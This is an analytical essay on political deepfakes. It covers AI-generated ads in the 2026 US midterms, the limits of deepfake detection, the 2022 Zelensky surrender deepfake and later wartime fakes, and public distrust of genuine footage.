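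The group's researchers followed up press reports, searched for AI disclaimers and watched for artificial visuals in the ads they already monitored. They missed subtler uses and called their own figures an undercount. The total covers any ad generated or enhanced with AI, including some that aren't deepfakes, such as one from the New York governor's race in which the Tooth Fairy struggles to find cash to give to children. Deck's comparison with 2024, an increase of more than 3,000 times, also needs some care because the earlier figure was only $50,000, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) introduced the tracking of AI ads as a new line of analysis, so some of the difference may come from more thorough searching, though no plausible undercount in 2024 could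 explain most of the rise. Even $187 million is less than 3% of the more than $7 billion that the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reported for the whole cycle.

*The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes AI-generated ads from several races. In Georgia, a Republican super PAC, an outside group that can spend unlimited sums, showed Senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with crayon and saying that God was non-binary. In Pennsylvania, an AI-generated Governor Josh Shapiro boasted of fast-tracking data centers after taking $5 million in contributions.

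These ads showed voters false words and scenes, as people had warned in 2019. But the best-known scenarios from that year involved a hidden forger and a video that would pass for leaked footage, whereas the makers in 2026 were mostly campaigns and registered groups that paid for airtime. A foreign operation came closer to those scenarios. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that deepfakes of celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats circulated for weeks. Two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees blamed Russia for an online campaign against candidates.

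The 2026 midterms count against the idea that laws had kept deepfakes out of the 2020 election. By October 2026, four states prohibited certain deepfakes in political ads and 27 more required some form of disclosure, far more regulation than in 2020. Yet in Texas, one of the two states whose laws Meneses had credited, Talarico became one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country. Platform rules also had limits. Frances Haugen, a Facebook whistleblower, told Xinhua that propagandists can keep altering a post slightly until a version gets through.

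Fear of embarrassment looks more important. The fact-checking site PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected the press and the public to react badly. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the site that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery was helping to normalize it. So this fear probably did deter campaigns somewhat, then wore off. The tools became easier to use at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the midterms how much each change contributed. The best-supported explanation for 2020 is still that deepfakes were hard to make and easy to do without, because it also fits what forgers did in countries with few rules.

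NPR published *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) after Talarico had won and Republicans had suffered heavy losses. Republicans had bought most of the ads, so their losses fit the view that people had overestimated deepfakes. The losses don't prove that the ads had no effect, because Paxton might have lost by more without them. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see the ads.

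Deepfakes could also do damage that election results would not reveal. AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026) accepts that they are not necessarily more misleading than other disinformation, but cites early studies in which people who had seen deepfakes trusted genuine news less. If that effect lasts, the warnings of 2019 exaggerated the danger to the election and gave too little attention to the loss of trust in news, though Chesney and Citron had mentioned it.

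### Detection since the Facebook contest

Facebook announced its Deepfake Detection Challenge in September 2019, with $10 million and partners that included Amazon and Microsoft. Simonite concluded from the winner's discouraging result that it was "a good thing" deepfakes had not swarmed the election. Meneses also cites research from 2020 in which detectors did much worse on kinds of manipulation that were not in their training data, so a forger with a new method has an advantage until detectors catch up.

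Detection is even harder when deepfakes are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million election videos are deepfakes, and that a detector catches 65% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine videos. It would flag 65 deepfakes and 9,999 genuine videos, so if a platform removed every flagged video, more than 99% of those it removed would be genuine.

General-purpose chatbots were still poor at detecting deepfakes in 2026. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes tests of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, by researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice. The tests ran from February to August. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. They did consistently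 reject election conspiracy theories. Because chatbots are not specialist detectors, the result does not show how much those programs have improved since 2020. It matters mainly for voters who might ask a chatbot whether a clip is real, and only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used one for information about the 2026 election.

A better detector would have added little for most of the midterm ads, because the sponsors were public and the candidates could object at once. Ossoff called the Georgia ads deepfakes on C-SPAN and demanded their removal. But a viewer who saw only the ad would not have heard his objection. The ad carried no AI label, Georgia law did not require one, and more than 70% of AI campaign videos had none, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

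## The Zelensky video of March 2022

The deepfakes in the American midterms mostly had known sponsors. Four years earlier, in March 2022, somebody released a fake video in which President Zelensky seemed to order Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. It was much closer to the predictions of 2019 than the midterm deepfakes were.

Ukrainian officials were publicly warning of a faked surrender by 2 March 2022, days after Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February. Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'*, a copy of an NPR report, mentions a video in which Ukraine's military intelligence agency explained how a state could use deepfakes to cause panic and confusion. According to the Houston television station KHOU, Ukrainian intelligence predicted this exact fake and told people not to believe any video of Zelensky surrendering.

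### What happened on 16 March

On 16 March hackers broke into the systems of Ukraine 24, a national television channel, and changed the text crawling along the bottom of its live news. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), which researchers at the Atlantic Council think tank published that day, describes the new text. It was written as if it came from Zelensky and urged Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons. It also claimed that he had tried to take Donbas, failed and fled Kyiv.

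The same day, a pro-Kremlin channel on the messaging service Telegram reported that hackers had put a deepfake of Zelensky with a similar message on Ukrainian websites. The channel shared a copy, and the file's metadata gave a creation time two hours before the upload. In the video, which lasts about a minute, Zelensky stands at a podium and tells his troops to lay down their arms. It soon reached Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and the Russian social network VKontakte.

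Accounts differ on what Ukraine 24's audience saw. According to Simonite's story, as quoted in Mind Matters' *What Happened When a Deepfake Got Weaponized in the Ukraine War…*, the channel said hackers had put a still from the video on its website and a summary in the crawling text on television. NPR reported that the video itself appeared briefly on the site. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, wrote that the network had broadcast the fake to millions of Ukrainians, which is probably an exaggeration, since the accounts closest to the channel describe only text on television.

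Ukraine 24 announced the hack on Telegram and reminded people that it had repeatedly warned them about this. Minutes after this announcement, Zelensky posted a video on Facebook denying that he had called for surrender and dismissing the fake as a childish provocation. The fake may have been spreading for longer than that before he answered.

Nathaniel Gleicher, head of security policy at Facebook's owner, Meta, said the company had removed the video under its policy on misleading manipulated media and alerted other platforms. YouTube also removed copies. Twitter took down posts that used the video to deceive but allowed those that exposed it as a fake. KHOU reported that versions of the video had drawn hundreds of thousands of views by the following week. On VKontakte, users kept promoting the surrender message, and some Russian commenters suggested that Zelensky had posted the video himself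 in desperation and then changed his mind.

### The forgery and its maker

The deepfake was poorly made. Zelensky's head is too large for his body, as Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) pointed out, and the body hardly moves. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake Zelenskyy video surfaces on compromised websites* (2022) adds that the head moves independently of the neck, the shadows are unconvincing, and the eyes snap shut and open unnaturally barely three seconds in. The lip-sync was passable, but listeners noticed that the accent and voice were wrong.

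The setting was wrong too. Zelensky had been recording informal messages, but this video looked like a press conference. 13News Now reported that VERIFY, a fact-checking team, ran a reverse image search and matched the background exactly to a photograph of a real press conference on 24 February.

Nicholas Mattei, a computer scientist at Tulane University, told KHOU he was surprised by the video's poor quality, because Zelensky had been a television actor and the forger had plenty of footage to train on. *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake* (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022) offers the sensible explanation that breaking into a broadcaster takes different skills from making a good deepfake, which still required a lot of manual editing.

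Nobody has shown who made the video, though its message and timing make Russia the obvious suspect. Ukraine 24 blamed "enemy hackers", and many reports blamed the Russian government. The security company Mandiant placed the video among organized operations against Ukraine, according to Dark Reading's *Pro-Russian Information Operations Escalate in Ukraine War*. But *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2023) found that Russia had not claimed responsibility and that no significant evidence of its involvement had emerged. John Bullock, a political scientist at Northwestern University, said he would not be surprised if Russia was responsible, but that independent forgers could also have made it.

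### Why it failed

Simonite's story appeared on 17 March under the headline "A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be". According to Mind Matters, he credited the deepfake's defeat to Zelensky's high international profile, clear stance and quick action.

The video's defeat is well supported, but the several reporters and experts who said that week that "no one was fooled" could not have known that. The only contrary claim comes from pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that these channels admitted the video was fake while boasting that it had made some Ukrainian troops surrender. The channels had a motive to make this claim, and without a named unit or soldier it is poor evidence.

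At least four things helped Ukraine: the warning, the quick denial from Zelensky, whom people trusted, the removals and the poor quality of the fake. They probably protected different people. Anyone who watched the video closely could see that something was wrong with it. But people who saw only the text on Ukraine 24 couldn't see the strange blinking, so the warning and the denial must have mattered more for them.

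A less prominent target would lack much of this protection. A government can warn the public about a fake of its president, but hardly about fakes of every mayor and member of parliament. Bullock thought people recognized the fake because they had been watching real recordings of Zelensky for days, and few people know a local official's voice and mannerisms that well. The official's denial would also reach a smaller audience, and Meta's head of security policy would be less likely to address the video publicly. Mattei asked what would happen if somebody made a deepfake of an ordinary person saying something crazy in a meeting, a video that news organizations would not check.

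The quality of the fake, by contrast, depended on the forger. Obscurity could even protect a target, since a forger would have less footage to train a model on. A surrender order from a minor official would also carry far less weight, so the people least able to rebut a fake quickly are often less useful to impersonate.

Other experts that week shared the worry in Simonite's headline. Hany Farid told NPR that this was the first such deepfake to "really [get] some legs" and probably the tip of the iceberg. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital threats, warned people not to assume that fake calls to surrender would always be so badly made. Shane Huntley, who ran Google's Threat Analysis Group, was more hopeful, suggesting that people might already be quite aware of how easy it is to fake video.

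Sam Gregory of Witness credited Ukraine's warning and Zelensky's speed with slowing the video's spread in the West. He was more worried about places where a leader could not challenge a fake as easily. He and Farid also feared that people would doubt genuine footage. Farid said that the next time Zelensky appeared on television, some people might wonder whether he was real. Danielle Citron, by then at the University of Virginia, said in the university's *Q&A* that context is often the best guide people have. Context helped in March 2022 because a sudden surrender made little sense, but it would help less with a fake in which a leader says something believable.

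### Later fakes in the war

A better deepfake, in which Putin announced peace, circulated on Twitter two days later. Snopes' *Putin Deepfake Imagines Russian President Announcing Surrender* found that somebody had altered his mouth in a genuine Kremlin video from 21 February. Some users thought it was Ukraine's revenge for the Zelensky video, but Twomey and colleagues traced it to Reddit in the first week of March, before that video appeared. The person who posted it there said it was fake, and there is no sign that it deceived anyone important.

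The clearest deception came in June 2022. The mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each spoke by video with a man they believed was Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, until his odd questions made them suspicious. Meyer (2022), in *A faked version of Kyiv leader Klitschko fooled mayors across Europe*, doubted that it was a deepfake, and Twomey and colleagues thought the callers had more likely reused clips from an earlier interview or altered the lips. Two pro-Putin Russian comedians, Vovan and Lexus, claimed responsibility without explaining their method. Klitschko's fame gave the mayors little protection in a private call, because there was no crowd of viewers to point out the flaws and he could not deny a conversation he did not know about.

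In June 2023 hackers put a fake emergency address by Putin on stations in Russian regions near the Ukrainian border. The Kremlin disowned it. As in the Ukraine 24 hack, trusted broadcasters carried the false message, but it is unclear how many listeners believed it. That November, pro-Kremlin sources released three videos of Valerii Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief. In them, Zaluzhny seemed to blame Zelensky for the killing of Zaluzhny's aide and to warn that he might die early too. DFRLab found awkward gestures and expressions in the videos but considered them more advanced than the 2022 fake. It did not report that they had changed anyone's behaviour.

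Propagandists have since faked videos of less prominent people. The Ukrainian watchdog Detector Media describes a fake of an official, Rostyslav Shurma, calling for peace on Russia's terms, in which the face does not match the voice and Russian phrases interrupt the Ukrainian. In August 2026 pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who seemed to call for surrender. The clips drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026), which summarizes research by the misinformation tracker NewsGuard. Telegram moderates much less than Facebook does, so the lawmakers lacked one of the advantages Zelensky had. But the view count does not show how many viewers believed the clips or already supported Russia.

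Ordinary soldiers are harder still to defend. In April 2026 Euronews (2026) reported on findings from Sensity, the company that had counted deepfakes in 2019 under the name Deeptrace. It had found face-swapped videos in which Ukrainian soldiers complained of absent commanders or said that abandoning their posts was the only way out. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* describes AI-generated soldiers and rabbis in videos from May. One video, which claimed that soldiers were dying so that politicians could buy villas, had 900,000 views. If a soldier does not exist, nobody can do what Zelensky did and post a denial in his own voice. (Strictly, invented soldiers are synthetic media but not deepfakes.)

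Simonite was right to doubt that every fake would be defeated as quickly as this one. But no confirmed case from this war supports the stronger fear that a better deepfake of a leader would make people lay down their weapons.

The most consequential deception may have happened inside the Russian army. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Russian units were using AI to fake the capture of Ukrainian towns. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, identified 35 videos that Russian units and bloggers had probably generated or altered with AI. In one, a soldier waves a Russian flag from a ruined building in Dobropillya, and the flag suddenly appears attached to the pole by its opposite edge. Ukrainian forces still held the city nearly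 three weeks after Putin announced its fall.

Daniel Mealie, who leads the institute's geospatial intelligence team, thought individual units were making the videos on their own initiative, although Russia's defence ministry reposted several. Commanders were probably passing such videos to Putin, according to UNN's *российские генералы начали показывать Путину фейковые победы в Украине* (2026). One source told the Financial Times that the army then planned its next operations around positions its troops no longer held. If so, false reports were harming the army's operations. But officers can exaggerate without any video, and it is unclear whether the fakes convinced Putin or merely illustrated what his commanders had already told him. Several pro-war Russian bloggers recognised the videos as fake and mocked the units responsible.

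### Real videos called fake

Twomey and colleagues tested the other worry, about genuine footage, by studying tweets. They searched for tweets from the first seven months of 2022 that contained "deepfake" and either "Zelensky", "Ukraine" or "Putin", excluding retweets, and found 4,869. They removed bare links to news stories, images and videos, duplicates, and tweets in languages other than English, German and French. Of the 1,392 left, 161 had too little text to analyse. One researcher did most of the sorting of the remaining 1,231 by theme, regularly consulting the others.

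Users correctly identified a deepfake in only 11 tweets and called real media fake in 60. In one popular example, Putin's hand seemed to pass through a microphone. This was a video artifact, but users cited it as proof that he was ill or in hiding. In another 85 tweets, users said they had lost trust in footage from the war, and in 21 they called the whole war a deepfake.

The comparison of 60 with 11 makes people look worse at this than they were. Another 25 tweets correctly explained why a video was not a deepfake, which brings the number of sound judgements to 36. The search also favoured false accusations, because somebody who calls a real video a deepfake uses the word, while somebody who believes a deepfake has no reason to. Twomey and colleagues acknowledge that believers are missing from their data. They also left out Russian and Ukrainian tweets, so the study cannot show how the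 people Zelensky was addressing reacted. (Their paper dates the hack to 14 March, and their article in The Conversation puts it on 18 February, before the invasion. DFRLab's report from the day itself is more reliable.)

The tweets also cannot show that deepfakes caused the distrust, since there is no comparison with earlier wars and some of the users may already have been conspiracy theorists or propagandists. The study does show that some people were using the idea of deepfakes to reject real footage, as Farid had worried, although the 60 tweets were only about 5% of those analysed.

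This complicates the case for advance warnings. In 36 tweets, people treated the Zelensky fake as something they had expected, which suggests that Ukraine's warning had reached them. But Twomey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training people to spot deepfakes also made them 9% worse at recognizing real media. In 15 tweets from their own data, people responded to Ukraine's openly artificial videos, such as one of Paris under bombardment, by doubting other material from Ukraine. A specific warning about a fake surrender seems safer than a general message that any video might be false, though the study did not compare the two.

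Twomey and colleagues also asked newspapers to be more careful about calling a suspicious video a deepfake, with the Klitschko calls as their main example. *Artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and wars* (Ahmad, Arif and colleagues, 2026) analysed 308 articles about deepfakes in the Russia–Ukraine war in 19 newspapers, each from a different country, and sorted them by the culprits, threats and remedies they described. The culprits included governments, technology companies, criminal networks and propagandists. The threats were political, ethical, legal, social, economic and security-related, and the remedies ranged from detection software to regulation and education.

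The study covers an average of 16 articles per newspaper, so it is better at showing the range of opinion in print than at comparing countries. These newspapers had real political deepfakes to write about, whereas reporters in 2018 and 2019 had mostly hypothetical ones. The dangers they described still went far beyond the damage anyone had traced to a deepfake in the war.
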